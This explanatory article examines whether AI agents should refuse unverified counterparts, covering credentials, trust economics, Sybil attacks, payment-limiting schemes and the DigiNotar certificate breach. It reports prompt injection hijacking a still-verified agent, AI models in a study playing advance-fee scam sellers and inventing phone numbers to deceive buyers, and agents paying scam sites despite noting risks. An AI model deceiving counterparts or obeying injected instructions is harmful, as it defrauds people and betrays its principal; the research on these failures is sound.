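# Should AI agents refuse to transact with agents they cannot verify?

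## What verifying an agent means and what refusal costs

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions for a person or organisation, called its principal. It may search, buy, book, negotiate, or hand part of a job to other software. The company that runs the agent is its operator, which is often not the principal. In 2025 and 2026, agents increasingly did business with parties, including other agents, that neither they nor their principals had met before. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online login), describes this as a problem of trust on first contact. When an agent finds an unfamiliar service in a public registry, the service has no information about the agent, and the agent's user has no reason to trust the service.

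An agent can refuse any counterpart, meaning the other party to a transaction, that cannot prove who it is. Proving this can mean establishing several different facts, and refusal has its own drawbacks.

In a hypothetical example, a dental practice's purchasing agent reorders gloves every month from a supplier that charges $202. This month, a seller's agent that the practice has never dealt with offers the same boxes for $200, payable in advance. If the seller is honest, the practice saves $2. If the seller takes the money and ships nothing, the practice loses $200. The seller's agent also presents a credential, a statement about itself that the buyer can check, and the check succeeds. What the practice learns from this depends on what the statement was about.

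### Five facts a check can establish

In the narrowest sense, verifying an agent means checking that it controls a cryptographic key. Software generates a matched pair of long numbers. The owner keeps one, the private key, secret and gives the other, the public key, to anybody. To sign a message, the owner's software combines it with the private key to produce a short string called a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can test whether the signature fits the message. The test fails if a single character of the message changes, and without the private key nobody can feasibly make a signature that passes.

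A signature on an old message proves little, because a thief may have copied it. So the verifier generates a new random number, called the challenge, and asks the other side to sign it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains that anyone can learn an agent's identifier and repeat it, but only the holder of the private key can sign a challenge that the verifier has just chosen. The glove seller that passes therefore holds the key for its identifier. This is useful if the practice has dealt with that identifier before, but it is of very little use on first contact, because a fraudster can generate a new pair of keys in a moment.

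Proving control of a domain ties the key to a web address and requires a third party. An issuer checks that the applicant controls the address, then signs a certificate, a short document containing the address and the applicant's public key. The buyer's software checks the issuer's signature with an issuer's key it already has, reads the seller's public key from the certificate, and sends a challenge to confirm that the seller holds the matching private key. Certificate authorities issue these certificates for websites, and *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that the issuer Let's Encrypt has made them cheap or free. However, the address may not belong to the business named on the page. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScamWorld*, traced a sponsored Google result to a shop whose operator controlled a throwaway .shop domain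 and used it to pose as the grocery chain Aldi, displaying trust seals that no issuer had granted.

Naming an agent's operator is a bigger claim, because the issuer has to establish which person or company is responsible for the agent, as a bank does with a new customer, so that there is someone to complain to or sue. Many registration schemes don't check this. South criticises one common method of registering AI software with online tools because anyone can use it to obtain credentials with no link to a real developer or organisation.

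Verification also requires checking the identity an agent gives. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten AI models play a seller running a familiar scam, in which the buyer is offered a free item but must pay for delivery in advance. Each model also played the buyer in its own conversations, as one of four characters. When the seller went along with the scam, three of these characters paid in 87 to 92% of conversations. The fourth, which wanted a detail that could help trace the seller, such as a phone number or full name, paid in 21%. Asking for such details stopped most of the fraud, but sellers could get around this by inventing them. Kimi K3 invented a phone number in 16 conversations with this guarded buyer and was paid in all 16. The buyer could not call the number because the experiment allowed only chat. The models were talking to copies of themselves, and the percentages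 do not carry over to human shoppers, but people who accept a name or number without checking it would be open to the same deception.

Whether an agent has its principal's permission is a separate question. To show that it does, the agent presents a signed instruction, such as one to buy gloves for no more than $250 before Friday. Google's Agent Payments Protocol takes a similar approach. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes how the protocol ties a user's signed mandate to the contents of one transaction. This mostly benefits the merchant, which wants assurance that the customer will not later disown the purchase. For the dental practice, the equivalent would be proof that the seller's agent may sell at this price.

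The last thing to verify is an agent's record of good conduct, such as delivering goods, paying refunds and doing work as described. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation, an agent's public and verifiable history, from trust, the private threshold that each party sets for a given task. An agent with a good reputation can still fall below the threshold for a risky task. It can also inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk work.

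A seller can pass checks on its key, domain, operator and permission and still steal the $200. A swindler can generate keys, rent a domain, register a company and give an agent full permission to act. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that web certificates authenticate domains, not conduct. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, the signatures and wallet addresses now in use give no information about an agent's capabilities, its level of authorisation or the policies it runs under. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes an identity credential to show who is acting and with what authority, and a separate profile to show how reliable the agent is.

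The gap remains even when the operator is honest. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes an agent that reads a web page or message containing planted instructions and starts to follow them, an attack called prompt injection. The agent's keys and certificate are still valid and it still passes every check, although it now serves the attacker. In the paper's terms, current methods authenticate the "container" of identity but not the "content", meaning the model, its instructions and its next intended action. One operator can also run hundreds of copies behind a single credential. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of an agent that proves its identity but exaggerates its abilities to win work. It proposes also testing the agent's current context and workload at the time of the transaction. That catches some false claims about what an agent can do, but it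 would not catch an agent selling gloves it does not have.

Even a genuine record of good conduct is only evidence, not a guarantee. Furlong's *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought* quotes the economist Partha Dasgupta, who argued that trusting someone to do a particular thing requires knowing their circumstances as well as their character, because a strong enough incentive can lead a trustworthy person to betray that trust. Five hundred honest sales at $20 are rather weak evidence that a seller will be honest about an order for $20,000.

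Identity does help indirectly, because a bad review has to be tied to an identifiable seller and a lawsuit needs a defendant. A key or named operator that persists from one deal to the next makes a record of conduct possible, as long as the seller cannot easily drop that identity and return under another.

### Who can refuse, and what they can do instead

Admission control is the rule an agent or platform uses to decide whom to deal with and on what terms. The agent can apply the rule itself, with the model reading its instructions and judging each counterpart, but Wu and colleagues give reasons for caution about this. They rebuilt 363 scam websites and sent agents running on six different models to carry out ordinary errands there. Depending on the model, the agents completed the harmful step, usually a payment, on 11 to 35% of the sites. In 220 of the 492 failures, the agent had mentioned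 a specific risk on the site and then gone ahead. The same agents recognised 97% of the scam sites when asked about them directly, but during an errand they often did not act on that knowledge.

An operator can put the rule outside the model. South recommends that one component intercept every request the agent makes and another permit or deny it according to a written policy, so that a clever sales message cannot change the decision. A marketplace can refuse to list unverified sellers or admit unverified buyers. A network intermediary, such as a company that carries websites' traffic or processes their payments, can refuse unverified agents on behalf of thousands of businesses.

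If the dental practice's agent refuses the seller, the seller loses one order and can try the next clinic. A refusal by a large marketplace is much more serious because it may shut the seller out of the trade altogether. The marketplace is then a gatekeeper, meaning that others can take part only if it recognizes them, and no single buyer can undo the harm from a mistaken rule it sets.

An agent has many options between refusing and accepting. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites a taxonomy by Hu and Rong that names six bases on which one agent may trust another: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. Stake and constraint suit a first meeting because neither depends on knowing who the counterpart is. A seller can put down a deposit that it forfeits if the goods do not arrive. A buyer can hold back payment until delivery, put the money in escrow, cap the amount, or order one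 box before ordering fifty. South adds budget limits, credentials that expire after a set number of uses, and a pause in which the agent asks its user to approve an unusual purchase, though people who see too many such requests soon start approving them without reading.

Squire's experiment incidentally tested payment on delivery. Faced with the guarded buyer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed to it in 30 of 30 conversations, GPT-6.1 Sol Pro in 29 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 26. The buyer still didn't know who the seller was, but it had nothing at risk. Splitting the payment worked much less well, because it only halved the buyer's possible loss and gave the buyer no information about the seller. The character that merely disliked paying in advance usually accepted $35 now and $35 later, and it paid in 92% of conversations. The scam's script included this split as a fallback.

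### The break-even rule

The sociologist James Coleman set out in 1990 the condition under which trusting someone pays, and Furlong restates it: the gain from an honest counterpart, multiplied by the chance of honesty, must exceed the loss from a dishonest one multiplied by the chance of dishonesty. Write q for the chance that the counterpart is dishonest, G for the gain from an honest deal and L for the loss from a dishonest one. The buyer should accept when

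(1 − q) × G > q × L, which is the same as q < G / (G + L).

For the gloves, G is $2 and L is $200, so the threshold is 2/202, or about 1%. The practice should take the offer only if it believes that fewer than one such seller in a hundred is a cheat. If the seller accepts a $10 deposit with the balance on delivery, L falls to $10 and the threshold rises to 2/12, or about 17%, even though the seller is no more honest and the practice has checked nothing new about it.

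Furlong gives a version of the rule, due to Humphrey and Schmitz, that subtracts the cost of safeguards from the gain. If arranging payment on delivery costs the practice 50 cents, G is effectively $1.50 and the threshold drops from 17% to 13%. On small purchases, safeguards can cost as much as the gain, which is one reason a cheap credential check is attractive.

The rule is advice about what to do, and the evidence that people follow it is mixed. Bolle and Kaehler (2006), in *Coleman's Hypothesis on trusting behaviour and a remark on meta-studies*, could not confirm it across earlier trust experiments but found support in their own, which used a wider range of payoffs. The rule also treats q as fixed, although fraudsters move to wherever the rules are loose. Squire put the computing cost of her simulated swindles, in which models played both sides, at about 2.5 cents per successful payment.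 At that cost, a $10 deposit is still worth stealing, so the share of dishonest sellers might rise in a marketplace that capped every loss at $10.

### What a credential adds

A credential matters to this decision only through q. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of the agents in a market are dishonest, and that 80% of honest agents hold a certain credential, as do 40% of dishonest ones. Out of 1,000 agents:

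| | Honest | Dishonest | Share dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 760 | 20 | 2.6% |
| Unverified | 190 | 30 | 13.6% |
| All | 950 | 50 | 5.0% |

This is Bayes' rule done by counting. The credential is informative, since an unverified agent is about five times as likely to be dishonest as a verified one. But it doesn't change what the practice should do at either threshold. With $200 at stake and a threshold of 1%, the practice should refuse both groups, and with the loss capped at $10 and a threshold of 17%, it should accept both.

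For a gain of $2, buying from a verified seller is worth the risk if the possible loss is below $76, and buying from an unverified seller is worth it if the possible loss is below about $12.70. "Verified sellers only" is therefore the right policy when the possible loss is between $12.70 and $76. Below that range the check is unnecessary, and above it even a verified seller is too risky.

The band depends on the shares of honest and dishonest agents that hold the credential. If dishonest agents obtained it as readily as honest ones, both the verified and unverified groups would be 5% dishonest and the check would be useless, however sound its cryptography. A $200 prepayment to verified sellers would be justified only if no more than seven of the 50 dishonest agents held the credential, compared with 20 in the example. If 99% of honest agents held it and the rate among dishonest agents stayed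 at 40%, about three-quarters of the unverified group would be dishonest, and refusing that group would be right even with the $10 cap. When 80% of honest agents hold it, most of the unverified group is honest.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any admission rule leads to some false acceptances, which let in dishonest agents, and some false rejections, which turn away honest agents that lack an accepted credential. Under the $10 cap, refusing all 220 unverified agents would save buyers $300 in fraud (30 agents at $10 each) but lose them $380 in honest savings (190 agents at $2 each). Buyers would be $80 worse off, even though refusal would stop more than half of the market's fraudsters. The 190 honest sellers would also lose their sales, which the $380 doesn't include.

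Those 190 are unlikely to be a random sample. Otsuka and colleagues argue that refusing by default filters agents by "organizational capacity", since large companies have staff and systems for managing credentials while hobbyists, open-source projects and small firms often do not. They also expect some excluded agents to keep operating. An employee with a useful but unregistered agent, for example, may run it through unofficial channels, where nobody keeps logs. Newcomers are at a similar disadvantage because they have had no chance to build a record.

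Wu and colleagues measured both errors for a very light form of admission control, a sentence telling the agent that some websites may be scams and that it should check before paying or sharing details. Across three models, the warning cut the success rate of scam sites by 24 percentage points. It also cut the completion rate for errands on legitimate sites by 3 points, based on only 53 sites. Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how common scams are. At the glove seller's stakes of $2 and $200, and taking the measured rates at face value, it saves more money than it loses if more than about one site in 800 is fraudulent. If the loss is capped at $10, that threshold rises to one in 41.

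Being cheated is also easier to notice than wrongly refusing an honest seller. A practice that pays $200 for gloves that never come will complain to its bank and to the marketplace. If its agent instead skips an honest seller without telling it, the practice pays its usual supplier $202 and doesn't know there is anything to report.

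## Economic models of distrust towards newcomers

An agent with no record may be an honest newcomer, or it may belong to a swindler who changed its name to escape a bad record, a practice usually called whitewashing. Where new names are free, buyers cannot tell the two apart, so they have reason to suspect every newcomer. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much suspicion a market needs to keep people honest and how much that suspicion harms the market.

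One of their examples is an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. For months, the group was in contact with a girl who said she was 15 and whose story turned out to be false. Afterwards the members agreed to give a coordinator proof that they were parents of premature babies. Many people stopped posting, and the atmosphere put off some newcomers.

### A market in which newcomers pay dues

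In Friedman and Resnick's model, a large population of players meets in random pairs, round after round. In each meeting, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. One player's points depend on both choices:

| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Cheat | 2 | 0 |

In one model, two players in a prisoner's dilemma each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Cheating earns a player one point more whatever the other does, but both earn a point if they cooperate and nothing if they both cheat. At the end of each round, a fixed share of the players leaves and the same number of new ones arrives. Players can see everything that has happened under another player's current name, but anyone can take a new name for free and look exactly like a new arrival.

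If names were permanent, a mild rule would be enough to deter cheating: players cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, but cheat anyone who broke the rule in the previous round. A player who cheats then gains one point now and loses two in the next round, so cheating isn't worthwhile unless the player will probably have left by then. The rule fails if players can change names freely. A player can cheat, take a new name, be trusted as a newcomer and cheat again, earning two points a round instead of one. Victims can't punish the player because they don't recognize the new name.

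Punishing everybody when one player cheats does not sustain cooperation in Friedman and Resnick's model. If all players cheated for good as soon as anyone cheated, nobody would have a reason to start. But they assume that players sometimes cheat by accident, for instance because a connection drops, and that a few enjoy causing trouble. A single case of cheating would then end all cooperation. Punishing everybody for a limited time does not help either, because in a large market somebody cheats in almost every round.

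Making a new name unpleasant to have does work. Friedman and Resnick describe a rule they call "paying your dues", under which a newcomer who meets a veteran cooperates and the veteran cheats. After one round the newcomer counts as a veteran. In their real-world examples, new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and new buyers may have to wait for their cheque to clear before the seller ships. When people trade cards from the game Magic, the one without a reputation sends the card first and hopes the other will reciprocate.

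Suppose a market has 1,000 players, and 100 leave and 100 arrive each round, so a player stays for ten rounds on average. By Friedman and Resnick's formula, veterans need to collect dues in only about 58.5% of rounds, chosen by a public random signal. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains one point, but has a 90% chance of still being in the market next round, now as a newcomer. In a round with dues, a newcomer who meets a veteran scores two points less than a veteran would (−1 instead of 1). A newcomer who meets another newcomer scores one point less, because a veteran could have cheated that newcomer. Since 90% of players are veterans, the average loss in a round with dues is 1.9 points. The expected loss from cheating is therefore 0.9 × 0.585 × 1.9 = 1.0 point, which equals the gain.

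The loss falls on honest newcomers, who expect about −0.05 points in their first round instead of 1 and recover only about half of the difference later, when they collect dues themselves. The market earns about 947 points a round out of a possible 1,000, a loss of 5.3%. In general, the share lost is α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players replaced each round. The loss is 0.5% at 1% turnover and 14% at 25%, so distrust causes the largest losses where many participants are new.

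Friedman and Resnick also proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large market where mistakes are rare. Veterans must be enough better off than newcomers to deter people from cheating and starting over. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to transfer value from newcomers to veterans, because someone then receives what the newcomers give up.

Friedman and Resnick's model counts against refusing newcomers outright. If a refusal leaves both sides with nothing, as mutual cheating does in the model, the newcomer loses one point and the market as a whole loses two. The alternative is to collect dues, as a buyer does by demanding a discount from an unknown seller or paying only after delivery. The newcomer then loses two points and the market loses one, so refusal wastes four times as much for the same deterrence. Friedman and Resnick note that starting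 newcomers on small deals is also less efficient than a transfer, although in practice it limits what a real swindler can take.

In the model, every player sees a complete and truthful history of every name, which no real market provides. On eBay, users apparently held back negative comments for fear of getting one in return. But the main result does not depend on players calculating as carefully as they do in the model. *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (2005) examines which strategies survive over time. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, does not survive against whitewashers unless new identities are expensive enough. Players who judge others by their record can defeat whitewashers only if they seldom cooperate with strangers, which lowers everyone's welfare.

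### Entry fees and once-only names

Friedman and Resnick propose two ways to spare newcomers this distrust. One is to charge a fee for every new name. If the fee is high enough, changing names after cheating is unprofitable, and everyone can trust newcomers from the start. The market could return the fees to existing members so that nobody loses on average, though people who stay only briefly would not recoup their fee.

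But a fee hurts some people more than others. Friedman and Resnick consider a market with 10% turnover in which a wealthy player minds paying only a hundredth as much as a poor player does. The fee must be at least 111 points to stop wealthy players from cheating and renaming themselves, since 0.9 × 0.01 × 111 is about one point, the gain from cheating once. A poor player's whole stay in the market is worth only ten points, so poor players stay out. If the market cuts the fee to ten points to let them in, a wealthy player gains one point by cheating, while the fee for a new name feels like a loss of only about a tenth of a point. For AI agents, the poor player might be a hobbyist with one useful tool and the wealthy player a well-funded fraud ring.

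A deposit that the market returns to honest members would be easier on the hobbyist, who loses only the use of the money for a time. However, somebody has to decide when a member has misbehaved and should forfeit the deposit. Plain fees need no such authority, which Friedman and Resnick saw as an advantage.

Their other remedy is a once-only name. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity and issues at most one such name per person for a given "arena", such as one auction site or a family of support groups. Other players cooperate with holders of these names, including newcomers, and cheat everyone else. The mild rule for permanent names works again because someone who cheats cannot get a second once-only name.

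The intermediary can certify a name without knowing whose it is. Friedman and Resnick compare the method, a blind signature, to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes a chosen name on a sheet, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside. The intermediary checks the signature and its list of past applicants, then signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet. Nobody can then connect the certified name to a real identity, provided that the applicant waits a while before using it so that the intermediary cannot guess from the timing.

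Once-only names exclude anyone who cannot prove a real identity to the intermediary, though they do not exclude the poor. The exclusion is complete because everyone mistreats players with ordinary names. The scheme also assumes that people will not lend their identities to fraudsters, and it needs a monopoly, because two competing intermediaries that did not share their lists would each give the same person a name. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the monopoly under a contract that fixes the fee and the turnaround time, with regular audits.

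A wider arena carries a cheat's bad record to more places, but it also links activities that people may want to keep separate. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a seller of sex toys who also sells children's toys and would rather not use one name for both.

### Douceur's result on fake identities

A swindler can also hold many names at once, which is called a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term and concluded that, without a central authority, members of a network cannot in practice tell that two strangers are different parties.

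His assumptions are generous to the defenders. Every message arrives, nobody can block anyone else's traffic, and no attacker can break the cryptography. He rules out direct physical links, since a separate cable to each machine would itself be a kind of central identification. Under these conditions, two strangers can prove that they are distinct only by doing something together that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within the same minute. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

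- An attacker with the resources of 50 minimal participants can pass as 50 of them.
- If the tests take place at different times, one attacker can pass any number of them in turn.
- If members accept anyone for whom ten existing members vouch, ten colluding attackers can admit as many fake members as they like.
- If honest members do not coordinate when they test, even the weakest attacker can multiply. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers needed, it gets 100 identities.

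Without an authority, participants could tell identities apart only if they had nearly equal resources, all tested each other at the same moment, and required more participants to vouch for each identity than there are attackers in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large network. They are no more realistic for AI agents, since anybody can temporarily rent more computing power.

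This is why designers turn to a central issuer, often without noticing. Douceur mentions a storage system that identified machines partly by their internet addresses and so depended on ICANN, the body that coordinates those addresses. A planned change to let machines vary their addresses for privacy would have weakened the system's security. But an issuer solves the problem only if it limits how many names each party gets, so one that certifies any web address for a small fee does not solve it.

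The result matters most for rules that depend on counting distinct participants. If a marketplace caps the possible loss at $10 per seller, a swindler who opens 1,000 accounts could still cause $10,000 in losses. Star ratings and one-per-customer offers have the same weakness.

### When an agent cashes in its reputation

In Friedman and Resnick's model, a good reputation is always worth keeping once newcomers pay dues. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) builds on that work but lets reputation determine how much money customers entrust to an agent. A better reputation then brings more future income but also gives the agent more to steal.

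Their agent has an average rating and a record of a certain depth, and together these set the volume of business it handles in each period. The agent can work honestly and keep a fee, a share f of the volume. Or it can steal a share θ of the volume, pay a fixed cost to re-enter the market, and start again with almost no reputation. It values income in the next period at β times the same income today, where β is below 1 and closer to 1 the more often customers arrive. Without a deposit, and if each deal changes the reputation only slightly, the temptation to steal grows with reputation when

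θ × (1 − β) > f.

Dividing both sides by 1 − β shows why. The left side becomes the amount the agent can steal from each dollar of business, and the right side becomes the fees it would earn on that dollar if the business continued forever.

Gatta and colleagues use a fee of 6% and a stealable share of 70% in their simulations. With β at 0.9, the left side is 0.07 and the right side 0.06, so temptation grows. If the largest possible agent handles $1,000 per period, their re-entry cost is $50 and a new name starts with $10 of business. Their formulas then give the following values for a smaller and a larger agent:

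| Business per period | Stay honest | Steal and start again |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $180 | $165 |
| $1,000 | $600 | $655 |

The smaller agent stays honest and the larger one steals, although the larger one has the better reputation. If β is 0.95, honesty is worth $1,200 to the larger agent and theft about $661, so concern for its reputation keeps it honest. A buyer should therefore be more careful with a well-reviewed agent that rarely has customers than with one that has new customers every hour.

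A deposit can make honesty worth more than theft. Suppose the larger agent must lock up 10% of its volume, which it forfeits if it steals, and locking up the money costs it 3% of the deposit per period. Honesty is then worth $570 and theft $555. But deposits also make honest business less profitable, and Gatta and colleagues show that honest agents respond by putting less effort into quality. If locking up money is expensive enough, a larger deposit can increase the temptation to steal for some agents.

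In these models, an agent that steals either has to start again under a new name or carries on under its old name with a lower rating. Theft is generally profitable in fewer situations when the agent has to start again. A marketplace that closes the agent's account therefore deters theft more than one that averages a terrible review into a long record.

The results are theoretical, with no data from real agent markets. The simple condition above holds only when reputations change slowly. In simulations with faster changes, temptation rose with reputation in some situations and fell in others. In the model, the agent has one identity at a time, so it cannot review itself. Customers respond mechanically to its rating, without considering whether an agent entrusted with a large sum would gain by running off with it.

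### Limiting payments through a network of trust

In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) propose a payment system for markets that anybody can join. The system would run on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. It would restrict customers by limiting how much money can be at risk with any group of counterparts, however many names they use, without identifying those counterparts.

Each participant trusts others it has dealt with up to a limited amount of money. Say a dental practice trusts a distributor's agent for $500, and the distributor trusts a glove seller for $200. The practice can then pay the seller $150 even though the two have never met. The money goes straight to the seller, and the system reserves $150 of trust on both links so that no other payment can use it. If the practice reports that the gloves arrived, the system releases the reservation and adds a direct link of $150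 from the practice to the seller. If the practice reports fraud, both links shrink by $150 permanently. If it reports nothing before a deadline, the links return to what they were.

A fraud ring can create 10,000 identities that trust each other for millions of dollars, but any payment from an honest buyer still has to cross one of the links from honest participants into the ring. If those links add up to $20, honest buyers can have no more than $20 at risk with the whole ring at any one time. This limit avoids Douceur's problem because it does not depend on counting identities.

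A new seller has no incoming links. It can buy one for a nonrefundable fee from a "TrustRoot", a participant that the system's designers assume to be honest. Each dollar buys a dollar of trust. Unlike Friedman and Resnick's fixed fee, this one grows with the harm the newcomer could do, so a hobbyist can pay $5 and start with $5 orders. A swindler who pays $50 and steals $50 gains nothing. But good reports from buyers add trust without a fee, so a patient swindler can still build up a record and then exploit it, like the larger agent in Gatta and colleagues' model.

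Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve on a network of 1,055 participants derived from six months of Ethereum transactions, and on larger artificial networks. They then introduced as many as 10,000 fake identities. The amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fakes when payment limits were based on the total number or value of good reviews, but stayed constant with AgentValve. Approving a common payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21.

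The system also rejected many legitimate payments. In a separate test on the Ethereum network, Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments between pairs of participants, none larger than about $12. The system approved between 13 and 50 of them, depending on how many routes it could use and how long they could be. In 44 cases, the network did not contain enough trust to carry the payment by any route. On an artificial network of 8,192 participants with six links each, the system approved nearly all payments once it could combine two or more routes of up to eight links. Zhang and colleagues expect real markets to become denser as they grow, but buyers most need this protection in a young market with many strangers, where the system rejected at least half of the payments.

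The limit also applies only to a single moment, so losses can add up over time. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the trust returns and the swindler can use it again. A malicious buyer can tie up other people's trust by repeatedly reserving it and never reporting. The TrustRoots are gatekeepers of a sort, since a newcomer that no existing participant trusts has to buy its first link from them.

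### What changes when the players are software

Each player in Friedman and Resnick's model has one meeting per round, but an operator can run 1,000 copies of an agent under one name and have them all cheat at once. A fee per name that is just large enough to deter a single theft won't deter this. Charges that grow with the money at stake work better, such as a deposit proportional to volume or AgentValve's fee per dollar of trust. Dues also still work if buyers demand them on every deal rather than once per name.

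Copying also helps established agents in honest trade. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a job market in which agents could take on several jobs at once. The more jobs an agent could hold, the more the work went to those with the best reputations. With only one type of job, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for complete concentration, was 0.70. With 64 types and a separate reputation for each, it fell to 0.24, because agents could find niches. Newcomers started with a rating based on the community average. This helps honest entrants, but where agents can freely take new names, any agent whose rating fell below the average would do better to return as a newcomer.

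An operator with thousands of names is a more serious problem for the dues system. The model matches agents at random, so newcomers cannot avoid veterans. In a real market, an operator's new names can trade with each other, build a clean history without facing any dues, and then approach buyers as veterans. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence of suspected reviewer rings on open agent registries. A name's age is just as easy to fake, since an operator can register names now and use them next year. Dues deter whitewashing only if the history that ends a newcomer's dues comes from parties the newcomer does not control.

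Once-only names have to belong to the people or companies behind the agents, because a program can be copied without any natural limit. All of an operator's agents would then share one record. This would stop an operator from using thousands of names, but one agent hijacked through planted instructions could damage the record for all the others. It would also link everything the operator does within the arena, which Friedman and Resnick saw as the main argument for keeping arenas narrow.

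A principal that customers can sue has more to lose than the players in all these models, who can lose only their reputation, fees and deposits. In the example based on Gatta and colleagues' figures, the larger agent gained $55 by stealing $700. An 8% chance of having to repay the $700 would remove that gain and, unlike a deposit, would not tie up an honest agent's money. If customers could reliably find and sue the principal, its agents would be close to having permanent names, and buyers could reasonably trust newcomers as they do under the mild rule.

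That requires a credential that names the principal, and a principal with something to lose. A swindler can put a new company with no assets behind each batch of agents, which is whitewashing again for the cost of registering a company. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect that the ability to insure the outcomes of agents' work will become scarce and valuable as the work becomes cheap. An insurer that had to pay for an agent's thefts would have a reason to find out who was behind the agent. Small purchases would benefit least, because few buyers would go to court over $200 worth of gloves.

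## Website certificates

Web browsers have checked the identity of websites for about three decades. They use a certificate, which shows that the site's operator controls its web address. In October 2026, Chrome began asking all its users for permission before connecting to a site without this check (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*).

### How a browser checks a site

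When the dental practice's browser opens a glove shop's site, the site usually sends two certificates. An intermediate authority signs the first, which links the shop's web address to the shop's public key. A root authority signs the second, which links the intermediate authority to its own public key. The browser already has the root's key, because browser makers keep lists of the roots they accept. It uses that key to check the second certificate, then uses the key in the second certificate to check the first. It also checks that the first certificate names the address the practice asked for and has not expired, and it may check whether the intermediate authority has revoked it.

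Root authorities delegate signing to intermediates so they can keep their own keys offline. If an intermediate's key leaks, browsers can block that intermediate and still trust the root.

When a step fails, the browser shows a full-page warning instead of the site. The user can usually click past it, although a site can tell browsers in advance to remove that option. When every step succeeds, the browser and the site encrypt their traffic. This arrangement is called HTTPS, and plain HTTP has neither the check nor the encryption. Stripe's *TLS Certificates*, written for programmers whose code connects to the payment company, explains that software without a screen follows the same chain. An AI agent that contacts a shop's server directly therefore depends on the list of roots that came with its software.

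A certificate chain is only as secure as the mathematics behind its signatures. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms.

A more familiar weakness is that most authorities on the list can certify any web address. Even if a bank chooses a careful authority, a careless one could give an impostor a certificate for the bank's address, and browsers would accept it.

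### DigiNotar

In the summer of 2011, an intruder took over the servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that the intruder had issued at least 531 false certificates, of which 344 named web addresses, including those of Google, Facebook and the CIA (Prins, 2011, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*). CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)* notes that the true number may be higher because the intruder deleted logs.

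DigiNotar noticed part of this quite early. A routine check on 19 July found 128 false certificates, and by the end of the month the company had revoked about 200 more. But it missed one for Google's addresses, created on 10 July, which did not appear in its records. When browsers checked a certificate's status with DigiNotar's server, the server normally returned "good" for a certificate it had no record of.

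Anyone who controlled the network between a user and Google could present this certificate, pose as Google and read everything the user sent or received through the connection. Somebody began doing this on a large scale on 4 August. The browsers' queries to DigiNotar came from about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, infers from these queries that around 300,000 Iranian users were victims. The attacker could have read their email and copied the cookies that kept them logged in.

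The first known public sign was a message on a Google forum in late August, in which a user in Iran reported a Chrome warning about the certificate. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to certify Google's addresses, and DigiNotar was not on it. Most other sites had no such protection.

Independent auditors had examined DigiNotar every year, according to ENISA, but Prins found outdated software, no antivirus protection on the servers he examined, and one weak password that opened every certificate server. Microsoft, Google and Mozilla stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates, which ended its business as a certificate authority. Prins had found no proof of false government certificates, but he could not rule them out, so legitimate government sites lost their trusted certificates too. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the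 Netherlands* describes the effect on Dutch public services.

### Public logs of certificates

DigiNotar did not know about the forged certificate, so it could not revoke it. Google had not seen the certificate either and could not object. Certificate Transparency, a Google project, addresses both problems by making authorities publish the certificates they issue. An authority sends each new certificate to several public logs, and each log returns a signed receipt showing when it accepted the certificate. A log can add entries, but its structure lets outsiders detect any later change or deletion. Browsers that enforce the scheme reject certificates without receipts, so a forger must either publish the forgery or hold a certificate that those browsers won't accept.

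Google's *Maintaining digital certificate security* (2014) describes false certificates issued by NIC, an Indian government authority. India's CCA, which oversaw NIC, reported that NIC's issuing process had been compromised and had produced only four false certificates. Google (2015) later reported that the Chinese certificate issuer CNNIC had handed its full authority to an organisation "not fit to hold it".

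Chrome phased in its requirement that certificates be logged. It began with extended-validation certificates, an expensive kind that gave a site a green bar showing its company name. *Thousands short changed by EV certificates that don't display correctly in Chrome* reported that more than 10,000 of these certificates, 5% of the total, did not get the bar, and attributed this to missing log information. In 2018, Chrome extended the requirement to all new certificates.

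The logs also let outsiders check the issuers' work. A Mozilla contributor called fozzie listed extended-validation certificates from the authority Sectigo in which the field for the holder's state or province contained entries such as "Default Province". But logging a certificate does not verify it, and browsers accept a false one until someone notices it. If a fraudster registers a new address and obtains a certificate for it, the log entry will be correct.

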